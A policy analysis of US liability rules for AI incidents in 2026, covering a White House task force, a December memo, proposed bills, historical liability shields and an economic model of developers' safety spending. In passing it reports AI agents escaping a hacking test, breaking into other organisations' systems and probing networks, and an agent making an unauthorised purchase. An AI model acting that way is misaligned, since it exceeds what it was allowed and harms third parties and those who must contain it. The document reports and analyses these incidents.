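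On 9 October a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, but did not name the penalty for failing to do so. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. One test model had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

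The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, where it discussed no new laws or rules. The charter gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's leaders, was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

The October warning may have had little basis in law. Nine days earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that existing law did not require AI companies to report when someone hacked their most advanced models or a hostile power exploited them. Lawyers Eastland consulted also doubted that current cybersecurity and product liability laws were strong enough for the federal government to act against developers over what their agents do. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security,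 a think tank, said "it remains unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models". Courts have few precedents for dividing the blame between a developer and a customer who instructs the agent.

This uncertainty weakens the administration's argument that existing law is enough. A developer deciding how much to spend on containment cannot easily estimate what it would owe if it did nothing.

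### Limits on regulatory liability

The task force met a month later, on 12 November. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a statement the administration gave to Reuters, officials discussed ways for banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael separately described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

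Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news page, describes a broader offer. The task force reportedly advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. According to the post, an administration official said the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

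Constantin's account is better sourced, and the difference matters because a developer that reports an incident may have caused it, while a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim. Leniency would then reduce the developer's penalty for its own carelessness.

The administration followed the November advice with a presidential memo to federal agencies, dated 7 December. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that agencies are to encourage companies to share information voluntarily, including about incidents they have no legal duty to disclose. Agencies are also to review their own rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report and strengthening their defences.

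*美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean report that also cites Bloomberg, adds that the memo covers individuals as well as companies, provided that they report in order to repair damage or prevent more of it. This condition is the closest the administration's offers come to covering containment, but it concerns the purpose of the report. If a developer reports a rogue agent and then cuts off the wrong hospital while trying to stop it, the memo would not clearly protect the developer from liability for the cutoff.

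The reports differ on what the 12 months mean. According to Stan, agencies are to spend that time encouraging companies to share, while the Korean report describes a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. If the Korean report is right, a company that reported an incident in December 2026 might have no new protection yet. Even a promise of leniency that took effect immediately would need to last beyond the 12 months. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company's lawyers would want to know that an agency could not use its report against it in 2028.

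The memo also cannot replace a statute. *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information sharing* (The News International, 2026) describes it as a temporary fix in case Congress does not renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 by 11 December. That act bars private lawsuits over the sharing it covers. A president can tell agencies how to use their discretion, but only legislation can take away a customer's right to sue, and a memo does not bind state attorneys general.

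The memo would therefore not have stopped any of the state investigations or lawsuits that OpenAI faced after the July intrusion. It might have more effect on an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's four leaders, and the commission had earlier signalled that it might sue AI companies over the safety of their products.

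### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists four possible claims against a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring these claims in federal court, generally within four years.

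A deployer, the business that uses a developer's system, could be liable for misusing the system or changing it without permission. Otherwise, it could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and able to pay. This would settle in advance part of the argument over blame that the lawyers in Eastland's article expect, and would concentrate liability on the company best able to shut a model down.

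The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, according to a section-by-section summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. If it passed, victims of the 2026 intrusions could try to sue under it, provided their losses met its definition of harm. Barnes & Thornburg warns that applying the bill to earlier harm raises questions of fairness and due process. Retroactive liability cannot prevent incidents that have already happened, but it could make developers more reluctant to reveal them.

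Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has circulated a draft bill with a similar approach, the Trump America AI Act. It would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The draft would override some state AI rules but let states give people more protection.

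The July intrusion led to proposals aimed at AI agents. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley called for legislation to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). By the next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill that would impose criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

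Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for the two kinds of company:

- An operator, who sets an agent to work, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

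Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. The test for developers would be much easier to meet than the one in existing law, which mainly covers people who intend to break in. Ohm told the senators it was hard to apply current law to hacking that no human intended. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped, so it could hardly have denied knowing about that ability. A case would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

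The same test could make a developer liable even if it had no part in the incident but lent responders a model with fewer safeguards. The developer would have known what the model could do, and if the model damaged a third party's computers, the developer would have to persuade a court that lending it with fewer safeguards was reasonable in an emergency. An exception for supervised help to the victim of an attack would reduce this risk without weakening the bill's effect on careless testing.

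On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for people who have no contract with the developer, such as the owners of a hacked website, to sue. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

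The strictest proposal is a model bill for legislators to adopt, written by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It would treat the development of frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category traditionally used for things like blasting with explosives. The developer would have to pay for any catastrophic harm its model caused, however careful it had been, and could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own. The bill would apply only to the few companies that train or control frontier models, not to start-ups, university researchers or businesses that use the models.

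Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would remove a careful developer's liability once the harm became catastrophic, while this model bill would impose liability at that point even on a careful developer. Such strict liability gives the liable developer a strong reason to contain an incident, because it has to pay for any damage it fails to prevent. That incentive weakens when the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

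### The arguments for each approach

Supporters of liability mainly argue that it makes companies design safer products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI Companies*, a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, Durbin said that allowing victims to sue would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Hawley asked in the same release why the law should treat AI differently from other products. Murphy has gone further, arguing that executives should face possible prison time if their products hack people.

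They also cite fairness to victims. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, argues in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable For Harmful AI Products* that "consumers have no clear path to accountability when AI products cause harm". The Future of Life Institute adds that proving a defect is a serious obstacle for victims. Proving one in an AI agent may require an expert to explain why a model with billions of internal settings behaved as it did.

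Some senators have linked liability to how companies respond to AI incidents, as well as to how they design their systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. This is persuasive for a developer responsible for an incident, since faster containment means less damage to pay for. The argument does not apply to an uninvolved developer, which owes nothing if it doesn't help.

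The administration's case for protection is that it would encourage companies to share information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, summed up the December memo for companies as "we are better when we work together". A senior official told reporters that the information would help government and industry understand and repair both old and new threats. On this view, a regulator that punishes a company for what it volunteers may receive far fewer warnings in the future.

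Events in 2026 lend some support to that concern. Constantin notes that developers often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But slow detection explains part of the delay, and leniency from federal agencies does not protect developers from the private and state lawsuits they have actually faced.

Durbin and Hawley want developers to pay for harm, while the administration wants companies to report it. These aims conflict less than the political divide suggests, because a law could require companies to pay victims and still bar regulators from adding a penalty when a company had come forward. Whether victims could use the company's report as evidence is harder to settle, and none of these proposals is known to address it.

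In arguing for the Illinois bill, OpenAI asked for relief from liability for the original harm in exchange for publishing safety documents. This has little to do with reporting incidents faster or containing them, because a developer would qualify based on what it did before the incident began.

### Duties to contain and report

A few measures deal with the response to an incident, mostly by imposing duties. The week OpenAI admitted responsibility for the intrusion, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. According to his office, the bill provides for shutting down or slowing dangerous models and for reporting incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

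A duty of this kind can protect a developer indirectly. Contract law usually excuses a company that fails to deliver a service because the government has ordered it to stop. A customer would struggle to claim breach of contract over the shutdown, and the developer could point to the order if someone sued it for negligence. The clean-up firms in the Gulf of Mexico won their cases largely because they could show what federal officials had told them to do. But a developer that shut its model down an hour before the order arrived might not have the same defence. A law that doesn't also protect early action could encourage developers to wait for instructions.

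Representative Lori Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, large frontier developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. Regulators could seek civil penalties and court orders.

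The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years and extend the 2015 cyber law through fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The extension would preserve developers' existing protection for sharing technical evidence of an attack. The effect of overriding state laws would depend on the wording. The covid cases showed that pre-emption can block private lawsuits as well as state regulations.

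California already requires frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York's law will do so from 1 January 2027. California's law also requires developers' published safety frameworks to describe how they would respond to a critical incident, and it exempts incident reports from public records requests. Under both laws, the state attorney general can enforce these duties through civil penalties. Neither law gives developers immunity from private lawsuits in return for reporting or containing an incident quickly, but a judge could consider a prompt response when setting a penalty.

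California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that two later bills he signed contain no "kill switch" requirement.

The closest the federal government has come to authorising containment on other people's systems is a memorandum of August 2026 that lets approved private companies take part in offensive cyber operations. It was not written for AI incidents. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *White House authorizes private sector to conduct offensive cyber operations* that criminals often hide behind computers that belong to innocent people. The memorandum does not state whether a company that damages those computers during an authorised operation could be sued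 or prosecuted. The firm thinks immunity would probably require an act of Congress, and it advises companies to talk to their insurers.

### What each measure would protect or penalise

The table covers the main measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it concerns | Whose claims or powers it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protection** | | | |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Original harm, in professional use | Injured people lose most claims against the developer. |
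| Illinois Senate Bill 3444 | Proposed in 2026 | Original harm, if catastrophic | Injured people lose claims unless the developer was reckless or worse, or failed to publish its reports. |
| November task-force advice | Advice to agencies | Disclosure | Federal regulators only |
| December memo | Issued, with agencies still to act | Disclosure | Federal regulators only |
| **Liability** | | | |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Original harm | Injured people and attorneys general gain claims. |
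| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft | Original harm | Injured people and attorneys general gain claims. |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in 2026 | Original harm from hacking | Prosecutors gain powers, and companies face civil liability. |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Original harm from agents | Third parties gain claims. |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Model text | Original harm, if catastrophic | Injured people gain claims without having to prove a defect. |
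| **Duties and permissions** | | | |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in 2026 | Response and disclosure | The government could impose penalties. |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Prevention and disclosure | Regulators gain powers, and some state laws are suspended. |
| California and New York laws | California's in force, New York's from 1 January 2027 | Prevention and disclosure | State attorneys general |
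| August memo on cyber operations | Issued | Action on others' systems | It grants permission but no stated immunity. |

Only the proposals to give developers immunity for the original harm would block private lawsuits, and they would apply whether or not the developer helped stop the incident. The federal offers in exchange for reporting bind only regulators. If a hospital under attack asked an uninvolved developer to lend it a model today, the developer would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law, its contracts and any indemnity the hospital had time to sign.

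## What the cases show about whether protection brings faster help

The case for protecting developers that help contain AI incidents depends on firms helping sooner when nobody can sue them for it. Older liability shields have been in use long enough that we can look for signs of this effect.

| Law | What triggers it | Who is protected | What people can still sue over | What injured people get instead | Evidence on speed |
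|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu law, 1976 | An act of Congress for one vaccine | Makers, distributors and unpaid vaccinators | Nothing against the makers, though the government can recover money from a careless one | Damages from the government | Makers left the vaccine unbottled while they lacked insurance. |
| Childhood vaccine act, 1986 | Use of a listed vaccine | Makers | Manufacturing faults and some poor warnings | A no-fault compensation fund | None on emergencies |
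| PREP Act, 2005 | A declaration by the health secretary | Makers, distributors, organisers and health workers | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | A federal programme that has paid few covid claims | Liability caused no visible delay in 2020, but the government was also offering large contracts. |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Monitoring or sharing for a cybersecurity purpose | Private companies | Everything else, including the attack itself | Nothing | Established sharing did not stop when the act lapsed. |
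| Good Samaritan laws | An emergency | Unpaid helpers with no earlier duty to act | Usually gross negligence | Nothing | Studies of overdose laws found little lasting rise in calls for help. |
| Volunteer Protection Act, 1997 | Unpaid work for a charity or public body | Individual volunteers | Gross negligence, wilful or criminal misconduct, and driving accidents | A claim against the organisation | None on speed. Any effect on the number of volunteers was too small to detect reliably. |
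| Clean Water Act, as amended in 1990 | A spill response that follows the national plan or the president's directions | Responders, including paid ones, but not the responsible party | Personal injury, death, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Payment from the responsible party | Firms responded in 2010, but might have done so anyway. |

Nobody seems to have measured whether firms help faster when one of these laws protects them. The two most informative episodes support opposite conclusions. In 1976 vaccine makers held back for weeks over liability, but in September 2001 construction companies sent crews to the World Trade Center within hours, without signed contracts or adequate insurance.

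The difference may be that the vaccine makers had more time to think. They were preparing for an epidemic that had not arrived, and their insurers could refuse cover before anyone was vaccinated. The construction companies were going to a site where people might still be alive under the rubble. If so, a liability shield would speed up a company's decision to lend a rival a model more than it would speed up an engineer's emergency shutdown.

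Most of these laws protect an activity, such as giving a vaccine or sharing a warning, and several left out something important. The PREP Act left out industrial masks, and California's Good Samaritan law left out non-medical rescue.

The table also has very little evidence about developers who caused the incident, because most laws written for emergencies protect helpers who did not cause the emergency. The overdose laws are the main exception, but they cover individuals and minor criminal charges.

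### How lawyers affect the response to a data breach

Research on data breaches shows more directly how fear of lawsuits affects companies during an incident. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They sent everyone they interviewed a summary of their findings and made minor corrections.

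American companies often put a lawyer in charge of responding to a breach. A company can usually refuse to give plaintiffs its confidential communications with its lawyers, or material it prepared because it expected a lawsuit. This protection, known as privilege, may also cover the work of forensic investigators if the lawyer hires them.

To strengthen the claim of privilege, lawyers control what investigators write down. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Many lawyers became more cautious after court rulings, including one against the bank Capital One in 2020, made them doubt they could keep such reports from plaintiffs.

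Some of these precautions delay the response while the attacker is still active. Several lawyers preferred to hire a security firm that had never worked for the client, because a court is more likely to accept that that firm's work was for legal purposes. The new firm then has to learn the client's network during the attack. Negotiating a contract between the client, the law firm and the investigators can add to the delay, though some lawyers let the work begin before they had agreed on the wording. One investigator said that privilege "slows communications at every level", and another said that evidence could disappear while questions went through the lawyer. Most of the lawyers let investigators contact the client directly about purely technical matters.

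Outsiders also learn less. Insurers almost never received written findings, even when they were paying for the investigation. Many lawyers were willing to brief the FBI, but only orally. One lawyer complained that other companies' lawyers had refused to share indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help others recognise the same attack.

Schwarcz and colleagues point out that the 2015 cyber law does not remove this caution, because plaintiffs can still use shared information in a lawsuit over the breach itself. That risk matters far more to a developer responsible for the incident than to one that was not involved.

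The lawyers' caution seems out of proportion to the risk. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand documents. The study suggests another explanation, that a focus on litigation helps specialist law firms keep control of a profitable business. Many insurers' emergency phone lines go straight to a law firm. If lawyers are in charge partly for commercial reasons, a liability shield might change their behaviour less than its supporters expect.

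Interviews cannot show how many hours any of this adds to a response. The researchers did not compare breach responses led by lawyers with similar ones led by engineers, and they did not interview companies' own general counsel. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) also concluded in *Lessons Lost* that lawyers' contractual and communication steps often slow the response. But that study shares three authors with the first and also draws on 69 interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

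In June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Cyber Incident Response* still suggested hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege. CrowdStrike, which investigated the July 2026 intrusion for OpenAI's lawyers, reported that outside lawyers had directed 49% of its 2020 investigations.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would begin with the breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would survive if the company shared its findings with insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose a standard set of facts that plaintiffs and regulators could use. The privilege would not cover security work done before the breach, because the interviews suggested that fear of disclosure had little effect on that work.

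### Waiving penalties for pilots who report mistakes

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a similar accident weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting close calls.

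The programme failed, even though the FAA offered to waive penalties. General Aviation News (2012) reports that nobody submitted anything, because pilots would not admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the pilots' union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving them. NASA removes the names before passing safety information to the FAA.

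The Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the programme. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, and had issued 7,436 safety alerts.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the conditions for the waiver. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

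- the violation was unintentional
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation or of when they should have become aware of it.

The waiver applies only to the FAA's penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue.

It is hard to know how much of the system's success comes from the waiver. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which began in 1968. When the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency later abandoned the scheme. This suggests that immunity matters, but the failure in 1975 suggests that it is not enough if people distrust whoever receives the report.

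In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver, which protected everyone involved in an incident from enforcement action if one person reported it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. Under a compromise, the waiver remained but protected only the person who filed the report. Reporting still grew, from more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 34,348 in 1998.

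Linda Connell, who ran NASA's aviation incident reporting system, writes in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* that immunity is a strong motive for reporting but not the only one. She observes that air traffic controllers gain less from immunity than pilots do and send fewer reports. The smaller benefit cannot fully explain the gap, because controllers sent 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports.

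Much of the early evidence comes from pilots' and business aviation groups that were lobbying to keep the waiver. Bond said the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought they had learned nothing significant from the system.

The closest equivalent for AI developers would be a report of a near miss, such as the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A similar waiver might have encouraged OpenAI to warn other developers that agents were probing its network, but only if the staff had recognised the danger. It would have been less useful once the agents were inside Hugging Face, because the aviation waiver excludes accidents and NASA's analysts have five working days to screen a report.

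### Leniency for companies that disclose pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar exchange since 1995. A company can avoid the punitive part of a civil penalty if it discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. If it found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%. The company may still have to pay any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm, so it too offers little to a company in the middle of a disaster.

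In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The results suggest that leniency works better when a company thinks the regulator might discover the violation anyway. However, regulators tend to inspect facilities where they expect problems, and those facilities also have more to disclose.

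AI developers currently face few inspections. If a developer believes nobody will trace an incident to its agents, a reduced penalty gives it little reason to come forward.

### Apology laws for doctors

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice suit. Legislators hoped doctors would apologise more freely and patients would then be less likely to sue.

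McMichael and Van Horn, with Kip Viscusi, tested this in *'Sorry' Is Never Enough*, using a national insurer's records. The records covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty, only some of whom regularly performed surgery. An earlier version of the study, described by Vanderbilt University (2017), used 3,517 claims from 2004 to 2011.

For surgeons, the laws made no substantial difference to the number of claims or the average payment. For the other doctors, the number of claims did not change, but contrary to what legislators had hoped, each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, according to a university press release on Newswise, and payments to patients more than doubled.

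The researchers' explanation is that surgical mistakes are often obvious, but a patient whose illness gets worse may not suspect that a doctor missed something. An apology alerts that patient to a possible claim. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can look for other evidence.

The extra lawsuits do not show that apology laws made doctors less open, because the insurer's records contain claims, not apologies. Doctors may in fact have told more patients about mistakes. In that case, the laws encouraged honesty and helped injured people get compensation, but failed to protect the doctors. Doctors who learned of this might become more guarded. Most of the laws cover only expressions of sympathy, so an explanation of what went wrong could still be used against the doctor.

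### Why some protections worked better than others

The aviation waiver protects pilots who report a mistake from losing their licence, which is likely what they fear most about reporting. An apology law only keeps the doctor's apology from being used as evidence, so the doctor can still be sued. The EPA's policy falls between the two, since it reduces a penalty but does not stop neighbours from suing over the pollution. The federal government's December 2026 offer to AI companies is similar in this respect.

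It also matters who receives the information. A pilot reports to NASA, which removes the pilot's name and cannot impose a penalty, whereas a doctor apologises to the person most likely to sue. The developer responsible for an incident is often in the doctor's position, because the victim needs to know at once which servers and passwords the agents used in order to contain the attack. Hugging Face could not have acted on an anonymous summary published weeks later. Confidential reporting to a neutral body could still help developers learn from near misses.

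Aviation, environmental and medical disclosures provide almost no evidence about uninvolved developers, which have no wrongdoing to confess.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of legal protection. When NASA took over aviation reporting, reports went to a new recipient, aviation groups agreed to recommend the scheme to their members, and a fatal crash was still recent. The number of reports later grew as air traffic increased and online filing made reporting easier. States chose whether to pass apology laws, and those that did may already have had a problem with malpractice suits. The study of those laws also covered only one specialty. The measures of success differed too. They were more reports from pilots, more disclosures from polluters and fewer lawsuits against doctors, and none of them shows how quickly anyone stopped a danger that was still spreading.

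It appears that no one published a survey or study in 2025 or 2026 asking AI developers why they were slow to contain or disclose an incident. The best evidence is still individual cases, and in July 2026 the longest delays came from slow detection. Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could measure how long legal review took if incident reports had to state when staff first proposed shutting a model down, when they consulted a lawyer and when the shutdown took place.

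## How a liability shield changes what developers spend on safety

Protection from lawsuits could bring help sooner and still leave people worse off if developers that expect to pay less for incidents also spend less on preventing them, an effect known as moral hazard. A simple economic model of accidents predicts this effect when a developer is shielded from claims over an incident it caused. In the same model, shielding an outsider from claims over its help encourages it to help. These predictions need several qualifications, and there is hardly any evidence from AI developers to test them.

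### The standard model of accidents

Suppose a developer spends x on safety before it tests or releases a system. The chance of an incident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an incident would cause a loss of L. The expected cost to everyone is x + p(x)·L, and the best level of spending minimizes this sum. *Liability for Accidents* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, explains that a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose this level on its own, because its own expected cost is then also x + p(x)·L.

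In practice, a developer expects to pay only a share, s, of the loss, because some victims never sue or cannot prove their case, and the developer may run out of money. It therefore chooses its safety spending, x, to minimise x + s·p(x)·L, where p(x) is the probability of an incident and L is the loss. A liability shield lowers s further. If s is 0.4, the developer stops spending when another dollar on safety would still prevent $2.50 of expected harm.

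Take a safety measure, such as a properly sealed test environment, that costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $40 million to $20 million, so the measure is worth twice what it costs. But the developer's decision depends on its share of the loss:

| Share the developer expects to pay | Expected bill without the measure | Expected bill with it | Saving | Does it spend the $10 million? |
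|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 50% | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | It makes no difference to the developer. |
| 40% | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million | No |

By declining at 40%, the developer comes out $2 million ahead and leaves other people $12 million worse off on average.

The example assumes strict liability, but American courts are more likely to ask whether the developer was negligent. If a court would treat the measure as part of reasonable care, a developer that buys it owes nothing. At a 40% share, spending $10 million on the measure would then save the developer $16 million, so it would buy it.

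Negligence law can give developers a reason to take safety measures even when they expect to pay well under half of the loss, but only if they know what a court will expect of them. Immunity from all suits except those for gross negligence would remove this advantage, because a developer could skip a safety measure without being grossly negligent.

### An uninvolved developer's decision to help

Now suppose another company's AI agents are loose, and an uninvolved developer could help stop them. Helping would cost the developer $5 million in staff time and computing power and spare other people $300 million in losses. There is also a 1% risk that the help goes wrong and leads to a $1 billion claim, which adds $10 million to the expected cost. Helping would leave everyone together $285 million better off, but the developer itself would expect to lose $15 million. It usually has no legal duty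 to help, so on these figures it would choose not to.

Immunity removes the $10 million in liability, but the developer would still lose $5 million by helping, so it has no financial reason to do so. For it to help, somebody would have to cover its costs, or it would need another motive, such as pleasing customers or getting the same help one day.

Protection changes the developer's decision only if those motives are worth between $5 million and $15 million to it. Above that range, the developer will help without any protection, and below it, the developer will not help even with immunity. This may be one reason why the historical evidence on whether protection brings faster help is mixed.

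Payment could replace immunity. The victims stand to lose $300 million, so they could easily afford to offer the helper $16 million. But there may be hundreds of victims, each hoping that another will pay, and they would have only hours to agree. If the government or an industry fund indemnified the helper and covered its costs, the victims would not need to negotiate.

### Opposite effects on prevention and help

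A shield against lawsuits over the original harm lowers the share of the damage a developer expects to pay for, so the developer spends less on prevention. It can also slow containment. Suppose that withdrawing a model an hour earlier would cost the developer responsible for an incident $30 million in refunds and prevent $50 million in damage to victims. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage withdraws the model at once. One that expects to pay for 40% would save only $20 million in damages, less than the refunds would cost, so it has a reason to wait.

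Shielding a developer that helps contain an incident it did not cause does not reduce its incentive to spend on safety, because it remains fully liable for incidents that its own systems cause. The case for protecting helpers therefore does not support the much broader immunity in some bills legislators considered in 2025 and 2026.

The separation is harder to make for a developer responsible for the incident, because damage done while containing an incident is part of what the incident costs. If a quarter of the $2 billion loss came from the shutdown, and the law protected the developer from claims over the shutdown, the developer would owe $1.5 billion. The $10 million safety measure would then save it $15 million, still more than the measure costs. But if the shutdown caused more than half of the loss, the same protection would mean the measure cost the developer more than it saved. Shutting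 down a model that hospitals and emergency services depend on could plausibly do that much damage.

### Careless help

Immunity also affects how carefully a developer helps. Suppose the uninvolved developer could halve the risk of the $1 billion accident by spending another $1 million testing its fix. Without immunity, the test would reduce its expected liability by $5 million, so a developer that had decided to help would run it. With immunity, the developer would spend the $1 million without saving anything in liability.

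In this example, careless help is still much better than none, and it remains worthwhile unless the risk of the accident rises above about 29%. If a developer would have helped anyway, immunity brings no extra help and only removes a reason to be careful. But some loss of caution may be useful, because a developer worried about lawsuits could keep testing while the incident spreads.

An exception for gross negligence preserves part of the incentive to spend on safety, but it leaves some injured people without compensation. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Haykel concludes that agents can cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent. The same could be true of an agent that a developer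 uses to contain the damage from another agent.

### Counting on rescue

If outsiders become more willing to help contain an incident, a developer may take less care to prevent one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) discusses a related problem that economists call charity hazard, in which firms take less care because they expect the government to bail them out. He points out that this help can take the form of emergency containment, which others pay for instead of the firm that did the damage.

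If rescue makes incidents less costly, it makes sense to spend less on avoiding them, just as a town with a good fire brigade can allow more wooden houses. But a developer that does not pay for the rescue can spend too little. Suppose outside helpers can cut the $2 billion loss to $900 million, at a cost to themselves of $400 million. An incident then costs $1.3 billion in total, and the $10 million safety measure is still worth buying because it saves $13 million on average. The developer bears only the $900 million loss, so it would save only $9 million on average and would not buy the measure. If it had to reimburse the helpers, it would bear the full $1.3 billion and buy the measure.

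This is the economic argument for the Clean Water Act's approach, which makes the company responsible for an oil spill pay for the clean-up and the responders' mistakes. Trout briefly examined the Deepwater Horizon spill and found that government charity was quite limited, although the responsible companies relied on public emergency services and money during the response.

Nobody has shown that AI developers skip precautions because a rival might one day lend them a model to help contain an incident, and it seems unlikely that they would. A standing response force funded by taxpayers would be more likely to tempt them.

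### Developers that cannot pay

A developer with $800 million in assets cannot pay more than 40% of a $2 billion loss, so it has the same reason to decline the safety measure as a developer whose shield removes 60% of its liability. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Immunity would weaken its incentives less than it would a rich company's, because it could not have paid much of the damages anyway. Exposing it to more lawsuits would also do little to strengthen those incentives.

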